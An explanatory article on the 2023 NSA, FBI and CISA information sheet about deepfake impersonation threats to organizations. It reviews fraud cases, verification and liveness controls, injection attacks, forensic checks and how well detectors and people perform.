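# The 2023 NSA, FBI and CISA information sheet on deepfake threats to organizations

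## The information sheet and the impersonation threats it describes

*Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* is an 18-page information sheet on the use of AI-made faces, voices and text to impersonate people. The US National Security Agency (NSA), Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 12 September 2023. It describes how attackers might use such material against an organization, then recommends ways to verify callers, examine recordings and prepare staff. The recommendations are advisory, with no deadlines or penalties, and the agencies offered the text "as is", without warranty.

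The NSA wrote the sheet, and the FBI and CISA contributed, according to the press release from the NSA (2023). The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps secure the government's military and classified networks. The FBI investigates cyberattacks and runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies protect their systems.

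The agencies wrote the information sheet mainly for the Department of Defense, the operators of sensitive government networks known as National Security Systems, defense contractors, and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. But a bank or a hospital could follow most of the advice unchanged, and the agencies cleared the document for unrestricted sharing.

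### Where the advice came from

Much of the content was one or two years old when the sheet appeared. Its definition of a deepfake is nearly word for word the one that Candice Gerstner, Emily Phillips and Larry Lin gave in *Deception Research* (2021), an issue of the NSA's technical journal. Gerstner is an NSA mathematician who specializes in multimedia forensics, and the agency quoted her when it announced the sheet. Their article also makes the sheet's opening argument, that fakes had become quicker and easier to make. A sophisticated fake used to take days in a program such as Photoshop, but free deep-learning software had cut the time, and anyone with a laptop and a little technical skill could run it.

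The recommendations go back to two papers from a Department of Homeland Security program for government and private-sector analysts. In DHS's *Increasing Threat of DeepFake Identities* (2021), the analysts argued that the danger came more from people's inclination to believe what they see than from the technology, and that a fake therefore did not need to be very good to work. The experts they interviewed disagreed about the urgency, with answers ranging from "an urgent threat" to "don't panic, just be prepared".

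The analysts published a second paper, on countermeasures, in 2022. Its abstract, held in *Hearings & Reports*, a collection of policy documents at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, covers three settings: media held by creators and by users such as courts and newsrooms, media spreading through social platforms and broadcasters, and live identity checks. The analysts also drew up a checklist. Two of its headings, on identifying deepfakes and demonstrating provenance, also appear in the sheet's first recommendation.

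The FBI had meanwhile issued two warnings of its own. In March 2021 it predicted that hostile actors would almost certainly use synthetic content in cyber and foreign influence operations. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes were scoffed at last year; FBI issues a warning this year*, the bureau also blamed unnamed Russian and Chinese actors for AI-made profile photographs on social media. The sheet's 67 references omit the 2021 warning but include the FBI's June 2022 warning, *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* (PII is personally identifiable information).

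### Cheap fakes, deepfakes and generative AI

Synthetic media is the general term for text, images, audio or video created or altered by technical means. The agencies classified it by the method used.

A *cheap fake* is media manipulated without machine learning. The agencies' examples include a photograph from which Stalin removed a man who had become his enemy, a video with repeated frames that make the speaker sound drunk, and footage with a substituted soundtrack. They said that cheap fakes can in many cases be as effective as more sophisticated fakes. This matters to defenders because software that looks for traces of AI will find none in a slowed-down video.

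A *deepfake* is media created or edited with machine learning. It may be wholly synthetic, such as a photograph of a person who does not exist, or partly synthetic, such as a real video with another person's face in it. The agencies cited a surge of AI-made profile pictures on LinkedIn in 2022, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that unsettled the stock market in May 2023, and a video in which President Zelenskyy of Ukraine appeared to tell his country to surrender.

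The models that produce this material are called *generative AI*. Gerstner, Phillips and Lin explained in the NSA article how one kind, the generative adversarial network, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into, say, an image of a face. A discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generated faces are hard to tell from photographs. The agencies also named diffusion models, which produce images and video, and large language models, which produce text, including fraudulent emails.

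### Detection and authentication

The agencies separated two ways of establishing whether media is genuine. In *detection*, an analyst runs software on a finished file of unknown origin. The software searches for signs of manipulation and returns a score or a visualization, which the analyst uses to decide whether to look further. The agencies stated that this method assumes that altering or generating media leaves statistically significant traces. They called the work a cat-and-mouse game because developers of generation tools respond quickly to each published detector. Developers can train an adversarial network against any detector they can download, using it as an additional discriminator.

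*Authentication* starts earlier, when someone captures or edits the media. A camera might compute a photograph's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, or a program might add a watermark. For a live call, the agencies mentioned active signals that test whether a real person is in front of the camera. The recipient later checks the signal instead of looking for flaws.

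This use of "authentication" is narrower than in the 2021 article, where Gerstner, Phillips and Lin took it to mean substantiating that data are what they purport to be, which would include detection. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two methods fail differently. Detection can miss a good fake or flag a genuine recording. Authentication is unavailable when nobody added a signal, and a missing signal is weak evidence of forgery as long as most genuine media has none. The agencies therefore considered detection necessary until everyone adopts authentication standards.

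### Three kinds of impersonation

The agencies described three main threats to organizations, which differ by whether the attacker wants to damage a brand, obtain money or gain access.

To damage a brand, an attacker releases a video or recording in which a senior executive appears to say or do something discreditable. The attack works because the fake spreads across social media before the company can stop or dispute it, and by then the share price or the company's reputation may have suffered. The agencies rated the potential impact as high, especially for international brands. This was a reasonable fear in 2023, but their evidence was thin and included no documented corporate case. The only victim they named in their passage on this threat is Zelenskyy, a head of state. The nearest commercial cases elsewhere in the sheet are the Pentagon image, which showed no executive, and a false tweet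 that led to financial losses, which was a cheap fake rather than a deepfake.

Attackers seeking money pose as an executive or financial officer and persuade an employee to pay funds into an account they control. This is a form of business email compromise, in which fraudsters may also pose as suppliers or lawyers, and may seek data instead of money. Much of this fraud needs only email. A cloned voice or a video appears to confirm the email, so an employee who doubted it may believe it after hearing the boss. The agencies judged these schemes far more common in practice, and several of their partners had reported attempts.

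The agencies' oldest example of voice fraud dates from 2019, when, by their account, criminals used deepfake audio to steal $243,000 from a UK company. The agencies presented the synthetic voice as an established fact, but they cited only a web page from Trend Micro, a security company, and mentioned no recording, forensic analysis or court finding. A human impersonator could in principle have made the same call, so the use of a cloned voice has been reported but not demonstrated.

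Attackers also use the same techniques to gain access to a company's staff, systems or information. They may impersonate a customer to take over the customer's account, or get a job at the company. In June 2022, the FBI warned of a rise in complaints about applicants for remote jobs in programming, databases and other information technology. Some of these jobs included access to customer records or financial data. Some applicants supplied stolen personal information, which employers discovered when background checks showed that it belonged to someone else. During video interviews, lip movements did not match the speech, and the video did not show coughs or sneezes heard on the audio.

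The FBI did not say how many of these applicants used deepfakes, and the Washington Examiner's *Hackers use deepfakes to apply for remote work and access sensitive data* described the frequency of the practice as unclear. The FBI also described the method tentatively, as "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes". A bad connection, or a second person speaking off camera, could produce some of the same signs. The use of stolen identities is better documented, and an employer can check for it without determining whether the face is real.

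### Were governments using deepfakes?

In 2023 the agencies saw limited evidence that state-sponsored actors were using sophisticated deepfakes. They made an exception for fake social media profiles and for phishing by text message or telephone. That exception covers the Russian and Chinese profile photographs in the FBI's 2021 warning, so those photographs do not contradict the statement. The Zelenskyy video is harder to reconcile with it. The video plainly served one side in a war, but that does not establish who made it, and the agencies did not identify its maker.

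North Korea's government places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities to raise money for its weapons program. Such fraud had been linked to the suspicious interviews well before the sheet was published. Biometric Update's *US grapples with deepfakes as barriers to successful exploits*, an article on the 2022 warning, noted that some defrauded companies had unknowingly violated sanctions on North Korea, though the FBI itself had not named a country.

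The FBI now attributes the employment scheme to North Korea outright. In its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau wrote that it had identified dozens of victim companies from complaints and had observed the workers stealing proprietary data and assisting cybercrime on North Korea's behalf. It wrote that there were "reportedly" thousands of these workers. The passage does not mention deepfakes, and the evidence for their use comes from journalism. The Washington Times (2025), in an AI-assisted summary of Associated Press reporting, stated that thousands of the workers use stolen identities and deepfake technology. Infosecurity Magazine reported in February 2026 that North Korean hackers had used deepfake video calls against cryptocurrency firms. It remains unknown how many of the workers alter their faces or voices, and how many would not have been hired otherwise.

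The 2025 impersonations are weaker evidence of state use. Impostors posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, tried to reach foreign ministers, senators and governors. The Washington Times blamed only "criminals". The FBI warned the same year of a text and voice campaign, which *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) attributes to hackers. Neither account names a government. The targets would interest a foreign intelligence service, but that is only grounds for suspicion.

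The agencies' 2023 statement was defensible at the time, largely because of its exceptions. It is now poor guidance for employers, because a remote applicant may be working for a foreign government, with or without a deepfake.

### Forecasts and figures

The agencies expected synthetic media attacks to increase in frequency and sophistication. CISA went further in its announcement of the sheet, writing that the threats had "exponentially increased". Neither text gives a count of incidents for any year, so readers cannot check the claim against the agencies' evidence. The only annual growth rate in the sheet is for the generative AI market, which is projected to grow by more than 35 percent a year and pass $100 billion by 2030.

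The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to separate AI-related complaints from the rest, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* noted in April 2026. The table shows the totals and the three categories most relevant to the information sheet.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
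| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.0 billion | $30 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | $363 million | $13 million |

A single year of data cannot show a trend, but it does show which frauds caused the AI-related losses. About 70 percent came from investment fraud, in which scammers use celebrities' cloned faces and machine-written conversations to draw people into fake schemes. The agencies did not treat that as a main threat, because it is mostly a problem for individuals. In business email compromise, the fraud that concerned them most in practice, AI appeared in about one complaint in 180 and accounted for 1 percent of that category's losses. The average loss was larger in the AI-related cases, at roughly $224,000 against $123,000 for the whole category, but with only 135 such cases, one or two big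 thefts could account for the gap.

These numbers are too broad because "AI-related" includes chatbot-written emails as well as cloned voices. They are also too low because victims can report only what they notice, and a good voice clone goes unnoticed. The FBI acknowledged the problem, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau repeated its hedged 2022 wording on fake applicants and added that direct losses were small, since the aim is usually to get into a company's network.

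Surveys of security managers give much higher figures. The research company Gartner questioned 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reported that 41 percent had recorded at least one deepfake incident in an employee's audio call during the previous year, and 36 percent in a video call. Gartner had surveyed 302 leaders in 2025, and the figures in its *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) were 43 and 37 percent. With samples of this size, a difference of one or two points is well within the margin of error. The share of organizations that meet deepfake calls was therefore high and roughly flat, despite the rise claimed in the title of Gibson's article. These surveys can't show whether attacks are growing, because they count a company with one incident the same as a company with fifty.

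Other surveys differ widely from Gartner's. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three quarters of security leaders had a *suspected* incident within a year. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) puts the share among US financial institutions at a quarter. The respondents and questions differed, and few companies can establish afterwards whether a voice on the telephone was synthetic. What managers report is compatible with any estimate between a quarter and three quarters.

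The agencies were also vague about the cost of business email compromise, giving a figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" without a period or a source. Victims reported far higher annual losses to the FBI: $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Those losses rose about 3 percent in two years, while reported losses from all internet crime rose by two thirds. Voice cloning became much easier over the same period, but if it has made this kind of fraud more lucrative, the effect is too small to see in the totals. Craig Porter, a Gartner analyst whom Gibson quoted, expects most attacks to keep relying on users, stolen credentials and weak account recovery procedures.

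## Verifying a caller and preparing staff

NSA, FBI and CISA gave two examples of impersonation attempts from May 2023, each against an unnamed company. Both attackers contacted an employee over WhatsApp, which most employers don't run or monitor, and both relied on a voice the employee would recognize.

### Two calls in May 2023

In one attempt, a product line manager was invited to an interactive call with someone who claimed to be the company's chief executive. The voice sounded like the chief executive's, and the picture and the home in the background probably matched an image of the chief executive from several years earlier. The agencies did not report what the caller wanted or how the call ended.

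The old image suggests that the attacker may have made the video from a single photograph on a website. Mirsky (2022), in *DF-Captcha*, had already animated a photograph live at 35 frames a second. If the manager had ignored the invitation and called the chief executive on the number in the company directory, the attempt would have ended before any video appeared, with no need to judge the image.

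The other attacker wanted money and changed channels twice. An employee answered a poor-quality WhatsApp call from someone who sounded like a company executive. The caller suggested moving to a Teams meeting, where the screen appeared to show the executive in their office. That connection was also very poor, so the caller proposed switching to text messages, then urged the employee to wire money. The employee then became very suspicious and broke off contact.

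The bad connection may have been deliberate. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) noted in *Discussion Paper* that attackers can compress a call more heavily to hide a deepfake's defects without arousing suspicion. By the time the caller asked for the money, the conversation had moved to text, so the employee could no longer scrutinize the voice or face but still remembered seeing and hearing the boss.

The employee could have stopped this attempt earlier by hanging up on the first call and ringing the executive back, or by checking which account had opened the Teams meeting. The request for money was the last chance to stop it, and the company depended entirely on the employee's suspicion. A rule requiring a second person to approve such a payment would have protected the company even if the employee had believed the caller.

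### What the recommended checks prove

The agencies advised organizations to verify identity during live communication, especially before financial transactions. They called for liveness tests and mandatory multi-factor authentication, which normally combines different kinds of proof, such as something a person knows and something they have. They listed a password or one-time code, known personal details, and biometrics as acceptable proofs, though these differ greatly in strength.

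A one-time code shows that the caller can use a particular device or account at that moment, but not who is holding the device. An attacker may trick the executive into reading the code aloud, or persuade a telephone company to transfer the executive's number to another SIM card and then receive the codes directly. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for online identity checks, recommends that providers find out whether a number has recently moved to a new user or device. Codes also depend on the company having identified the person correctly at enrollment. Someone hired under a stolen identity gets a genuine company login and passes every later check.

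Known personal details, such as a date of birth or an employee number, are the weakest item on the list because they prove only that the caller has the information. The agencies reported in the sheet that fake job applicants had used stolen personal information. NIST states that knowing a Social Security number is not sufficient evidence of identity. A question about something that only two colleagues discussed last week is better, provided the answer is not in a hacked mailbox.

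Biometrics show that a voice or face resembles a stored sample. NIST requires face-matching and similar systems to confuse two people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, but that limit covers accidental matches, not deepfakes built to match. The agencies noted that new speech models could capture a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. A voiceprint alone is therefore a poor safeguard for a payment.

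### Liveness tests and injection attacks

A liveness test is supposed to fill this gap by checking that the sample comes from a person who is present now. An impostor can cheat it in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, the impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video playing on another screen. In an *injection attack*, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds false video or audio directly into the system.

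Many signs of a presentation attack come from the object in front of the camera, such as the edges and glare of a screen, and injected video need not have them. Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, says in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness systems easily recognize a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a motive to bypass the camera.

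The agencies recommended looking at companies that offer liveness tests "powered by virtual injection techniques", and named ID R&D, FaceTec and iProov. But injection is the attack, not the technology behind the test. The ID R&D page they cited has "Injection Attack Detection" in its title, so they presumably meant tests that detect injection. This error could mislead a buyer, because a product may pass every test with masks and screens and still accept injected video.

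NIST now treats the two attacks separately. For presentation attacks, a provider that collects biometrics remotely must use a system that accepts fewer than 7 percent of impostor attempts in standardized tests. That requirement is modest, because an attacker who could try ten times, with an independent 7 percent chance each time, would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A provider therefore also has to limit retries.

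To counter injection, NIST requires technical controls that increase confidence that a real sensor produced the video, such as detecting a virtual camera (software that poses as a physical one). Providers must also analyze submitted media for signs of forgery and send it only over authenticated, protected channels. NIST recommends that they authenticate the camera or device as well. Staff who conduct the check by live video must be trained to notice delays and poor synchronization, and the procedure must include random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. NIST concedes that liveness detection makes injection harder but cannot stop every such attack.

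The European counterpart, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), is a specification for testing products. Its publisher, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), found that no national or international standard for injection attacks existed. The specification defines such an attack as replacing the user's original biometric sample before the system extracts the features it will compare. It covers how to plan an evaluation and how to rate an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes. Laboratories must also test whether the system accepts legitimate users, because it could block every attack by rejecting everyone.

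CEN approved the document for provisional use, initially for three years, and the document does not require any company to buy a tested product. The Swedish standards institute lists an edition with the same scope, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), as valid and approved in February 2026. A bank or an employer can use the document to ask a supplier for results from injection attack tests as well as presentation attack tests.

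Both documents cover systems that establish or verify identity, such as those used to open an account. An accounts clerk who takes a phone call from the boss has no such system to verify the caller.

### Testing the person on a video call

Researchers have tried to bring liveness testing into ordinary video calls. As an example of an active signal, the agencies cited a 2022 paper by Candice Gerstner, the NSA mathematician behind the 2021 article on deepfakes, and Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics. Their method, *active illumination*, changes the color of the caller's screen in a known pattern and checks for the same changes in the light reflected from the caller's face. A real face close to the screen should reflect the pattern. The method depends on deepfake programs failing to reproduce those changes accurately and in time.

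In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) write that room light and makeup can weaken the signal, and they look instead for the reflection of a screen pattern in the caller's corneas. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) introduced SFake, a smartphone method that makes the caller's phone vibrate. The vibration blurs a real face in a predictable way that a generated face may not match. Both methods need software that controls the caller's screen or phone. An attacker who can choose the channel will choose one without such a test, as both attackers did in May 2023.

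A person can also test a caller without special software. Mirsky proposed asking a suspicious caller to do something that is easy for a human but hard for a live deepfake, such as turning around, pressing on their nose, dropping an object or humming a tune. The attacker's model then has to generate footage unlike its training data, which should cause visible errors. Mirsky's application would choose the request and check the response automatically, but an employee could do both unaided.

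The evidence for this was slight. Mirsky tried a sample of the requests against one deepfake program and published screenshots, without error rates. He also wrote that no deepfake technology available in 2022 could render a head at oblique angles. He expected such limits to diminish, but argued that defenders could add new requests faster than attackers could train for them. A successful head turn is therefore very weak evidence today that a caller is real, though an employee still has good reason to hang up on a caller who refuses or fails the request.

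### Call-back and second approval

The sheet mentions "procedures for the execution of financial transactions", but it omits the two checks that would have helped most in May 2023, calling the person back and requiring a second approver. Perhaps the agencies took both for granted as ordinary accounting controls. The omission is still the most serious gap in their advice on live calls, because these checks work however good the fake is.

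In a call-back, the employee ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender on a number or channel already known to be theirs. Frankovits and Mirsky recommended the same general approach two months before the sheet appeared. They considered searching a call for flaws "a losing battle" and suggested checking facts outside it, such as whether the real person is in a call at that moment. A call-back fails if the employee uses a number the caller supplied, or if the attacker has taken over the real number.

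Requiring a second approval prevents any single employee from releasing a large payment. It fails if the second person trusts the first without checking, or if the attacker deceives both. The approver therefore needs to verify the request independently, and the payment system, not the person making the request, should choose the approver.

The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after a finance employee joined a video conference with someone who appeared to be the chief financial officer. *Shaking the Fake*, citing CNN, attributes the deception to real-time deepfakes. Unexpectedly asking the apparent executive to move might have exposed a crude fake. Calling the finance chief's known number would have been much more reliable, since the real executive knew nothing of the transfers. An approver who had not attended the meeting could also have stopped the transfers by making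 that call.

The scheme that US prosecutors made public in November 2026 was larger and more carefully designed to get past such checks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of defrauding companies around the world by imitating voices and faces. The alleged losses are at least $129 million, more than four times the AI-related business email compromise losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025, although the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and had victims abroad.

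No court has tested these allegations, and extradition requests for all three men were pending when prosecutors announced the charges. Sheetrit's lawyers told Kapko that their client "has no connection to this matter" (*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, 2026).

According to the indictment, as Kapko described it, the group looked for employees with enough authority to approve large transfers. An employee then received an email, sent through an electronic signature company, in which the supposed chief executive asked for help with a confidential transaction. The employee had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before contacting an outside lawyer. The group allegedly imitated the chief executive's voice or image in calls and also posed as the lawyers, who supposedly worked at some of the world's largest firms. Finally, the employee received instructions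 to wire the money.

ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six losses, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. They add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

An employee who called the fake lawyer might have felt that they had checked the request, when they had only called another member of the group. Calling the law firm's published switchboard, or the chief executive's known number, would have exposed the fraud. A liveness test would have been little use against the lawyer, because the employee probably did not know the real lawyer's face or voice. Soall allegedly played British lawyers by reading from a handwritten script.

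Under that script, according to Brinsa in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, an employee who asked whether anyone else had signed an agreement would hear that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. Checking with a colleague then felt like going behind the chief executive's back. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* lists urgency and secrecy as warning signs. But genuine acquisitions are confidential too, so staff cannot refuse every secret request. A company can state in advance that no confidentiality agreement prevents an employee from verifying a payment.

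Some evidence suggests that a second check worked in this scheme. Brinsa, citing the indictment, reports that an employee of a New York investment bank authorized a wire in an attempted theft of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. Kapko lists a New York investment company that lost $2.8 million. If these are the same company, the accounts conflict, and the example is weak evidence until the court record settles which is correct.

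### Plans, rehearsals and training

A call-back rule doesn't work if employees are afraid to apply it to the chief executive. Frankovits and Mirsky pointed out that a victim may continue a call even after software has flagged it, because the apparent boss is angry and the warning might be wrong. This is a good reason to include executives in rehearsals, as the agencies advise. Executives can tell staff that they expect to be called back and show that they mean it.

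The agencies recommended that security teams write response plans for several kinds of deepfake, ranked by likelihood and by the organization's weaknesses. A company with a famous brand might first plan for a fake video of its chief executive, while one that makes many remote payments might start with fraud. The agencies then advised holding several tabletop exercises, in which participants, including the likely targets, talk through an imagined attack. One exercise could draw on the November 2026 charges, with the employee having signed the agreement, the lawyer on the line, and the bank closing in an hour.

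The agencies' training advice covered the main uses of deepfakes, the procedure for responding to a suspected fake, and how to report one inside the organization. But the resources they listed, from the SANS Institute, the MIT Media Lab and Microsoft, offered lessons in spotting or detecting deepfakes, a skill that becomes less useful as the fakes improve. According to *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes* (Poireault, 2026), Gartner now advises companies to move away from teaching employees to "spot the fake". It recommends making verification standard for any consequential request and using trusted channels to approve payments and recover accounts.

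Gartner's approach is more sensible, but neither Gartner nor the agencies offered measurements showing that training or rehearsal reduces losses. The agencies cited a blog post by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to support the value of exercises. A company can still measure its own behavior by sending staff simulated payment requests and counting how many they verify through a known channel before acting. That would be a much better indicator of whether its money is safe than scores on a quiz about blurred ears or odd blinking.

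The agencies directed defense organizations to report attacks to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and listed the FBI as another contact. They said the purpose of reporting was to spread awareness of attackers' methods. They did not mention that a defrauded company should first call its own bank to try to recall the transfer. Kapko reports that in the 2026 case the money allegedly went to accounts in at least nine countries and then into cryptocurrency, so a response plan needs the bank's fraud number on its first page.

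## Checking recordings and marking genuine ones

NSA, FBI and CISA recommended passive detection for recordings that are already spreading, where an employee can't hang up and ring back as they could with a suspicious caller. Passive detection means working out from the file and its history whether the recording is genuine. The agencies listed the steps in order, beginning with those that need little skill.

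### Copying, searching and reading the metadata

The examiner first copies the file and works only on the copy, to preserve the original as evidence. The examiner then computes a cryptographic hash of each file. If the hashes match, the files are identical, but both could still be fake, because a deepfake and its exact copy also have the same hash.

The examiner then checks whether whoever supplied the file is reputable. Reputation affects how likely the file is to be genuine but doesn't settle the question, because a fake can be posted from a newsroom's hacked account and an anonymous troublemaker can leak a real recording. A company can also ask the executive in the clip, and anyone else who would have been in the room, whether the recording is genuine, though the executive may have reasons to deny a real one.

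A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture or video frame. A match can nearly prove that a video was altered, for instance if it is an older interview where the speaker wears the same tie in the same room but says something different. Finding no match is little evidence that the video is genuine, because a wholly generated video has no earlier version and a forger may have used unpublished footage.

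Professional labelers rely heavily on searches for a file's original source. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Their team tried to find each original by searching for the image or the quoted words, checked whether the source was trustworthy, and examined the file for signs of AI. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels, the leader disagreed with 6.6 percent of those for videos, 7.9 percent for audio and 9 percent for images. Most disagreements were over whether the file could be judged real or fake at all.

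The agencies suggested checking recordings for physical impossibilities, such as feet that do not touch the ground, and for noise that someone may have added to hide defects. A real impossibility is strong evidence of manipulation, but noise is much weaker because many genuine recordings are noisy.

Metadata is information stored with the file, such as the device, time, location and editing software. The agencies wrote that "all metadata intact is an indication of authenticity", which is too strong, because anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata with free software or copy it from a real photograph. They were more careful about missing metadata. If some is gone, they wrote, the file may have been manipulated and needs further investigation. If all of it is gone, a social media platform may have removed it automatically. Metadata is most useful for catching careless forgers, who may leave in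 the name of an editing program or a date before the camera went on sale.

### Physics, compression and traces of the generator

The first advanced steps are tests based on physics. In a photograph, the parallel edges of a table should converge on a single vanishing point, and lines drawn from shadows through the objects that cast them should point to the light source. These tests don't depend on which program made the fake, and they often still work when image quality drops. But they need a suitable scene, and a head in front of a plain wall offers almost nothing to measure. For voices, the agencies cited a method based on fluid dynamics, which estimates the vocal tract that would have produced a sound and checks whether a human could have one of that shape.

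Formats such as JPEG and MP4 discard detail each time someone saves a file, so a pasted region may have a different compression history from its surroundings. Compression tests can detect this difference, which shows editing, though the edit may be innocent. The agencies warned that compression also destroys many forensic traces, so a clip that has passed through a messaging app may have few left.

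The last group of tools detects particular kinds of manipulation. The agencies pointed to an NVIDIA detector for images from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network, and to plug-ins that flag fake profile pictures. A positive result can suggest which kind of program made an image, but a negative result only helps rule out the generators the tool covers. Chandra and colleagues tested two open-source video detectors and found that they were on average 21.3 percent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. Further training on such videos cut the gap to 5.4 percent.

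### Models of one person

The agencies suggested *person-of-interest models* for people whom attackers are especially likely to imitate. Such a model learns from genuine recordings how one person moves or speaks, then flags clips that do not fit. Because it checks identity instead of looking for traces of AI, it can also catch some fakes made without AI. The agencies cited two papers from 2022 that show how differently these models can work.

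*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) used 506 minutes of genuine video from four settings, including press briefings and a bunker. Software tracked 20 features of Zelenskyy's face and head and 12 positions of his shoulders, elbows and wrists. The model measured how closely each pair of these measurements moved together over ten seconds, which gave 496 correlations. For example, Zelenskyy's nods coincided with particular hand movements.

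The combined model accepted 97.1 percent of genuine clips. It rejected 94.9 percent of clips from three lip-sync fakes made for the study, and every clip from the video in which he appeared to surrender. A model using facial features alone caught 17.4 percent of the lip-sync clips, and one using gestures alone caught 12.1 percent. The general detector that won a 2020 competition caught 1.7 percent of the clips from the surrender video.

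These results rest on about three minutes of fake Zelenskyy footage. The score on genuine clips is probably too high, because Boháček and Farid cut the video into overlapping clips and divided them at random between training and testing. The model had therefore often seen half of a test clip during training. Even with that score of 97.1 percent, it would wrongly flag about one of the 30 clips in a genuine five-minute speech. They also cautioned that mannerisms change with the setting, so a model trained on formal addresses may misjudge a relaxed interview.

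*Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that needs only about ten minutes of genuine video of a person to check other clips of them. The researchers first trained it on videos of thousands of other people, teaching it to place segments of the same person close together and segments of different people far apart. To check a clip, the system compares the face and voice in each three-second segment with the closest genuine segment. Variety mattered more than length, and several short reference videos worked better than one long one.

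They scored detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. Their system averaged 94.6 percent on high-quality video and 93.9 percent after heavy compression. The best competing detector on high-quality video scored 92.3 percent, but fell to 69.4 percent after heavy compression.

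The system did much worse than its average on fakes that altered only the picture and kept the person's real voice. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of genuine videos, it caught only 37.3 percent of these, compared with 95.6 percent of fakes in which both face and voice were false.

Both papers predate generators that produce a whole scene, hands included, from a text prompt or a single frame. Boháček and Farid expected their combination of signals to hold up "for at least a few years", and that period has passed. An organization that wants such a model should follow the agencies' advice to collect genuine recordings in advance, from varied settings, and then test the model on current fakes of the same person.

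### How detectors and people perform now

General detectors don't need recordings of a particular person, but they do far worse on fakes in circulation than on laboratory collections. Chandra and colleagues tested nine open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Compared with earlier tests, average AUC fell by 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. They reported a 50 percent drop for video, but the scores they list show a drop of about 41 percent.

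Commercial products did better, with the best reaching 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Background music was a particular problem for the open-source audio detectors, even after further training, and anyone can add music to a fake. The products date from December 2024, and the files were unusually hard because people had submitted them when unsure whether they were real.

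Detectors trained on older deepfakes can fail on video from newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) matched 271 real clips of people speaking with 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. The detector that did best on an older collection, with an AUC of 94.3 percent, scored 49.8 percent on the new one, no better than guessing. The highest score among the nine detectors was 69.7 percent. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and the test included no commercial products. A company buying a detector should therefore ask which generators it was tested on, and when.

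Detectors can fail because they learn incidental features of their training data instead of signs of forgery, which *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes as shortcut learning. *VendorBench-100* (2026) also cites studies in which image detectors performed worse after images were recompressed or resized, which happens to most files that people share.

People have also become worse at spotting fakes. Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues identified 52.6 percent of the new fakes, against 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two other recent collections. They still had some ability to tell fake from real, though far too little to rely on, while the paper's title says that we cannot do so anymore. They called only 24 percent of genuine clips fake, whereas guessing would have led them to call real and fake clips "fake" equally often. The clips were also silent and lasted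 five seconds, so viewers could not judge the voice or what the person said.

The 87 participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) were right 60 percent of the time when judging an even mix of real and generated videos. They often mistook real nature footage for AI, so suspicion also leads to errors.

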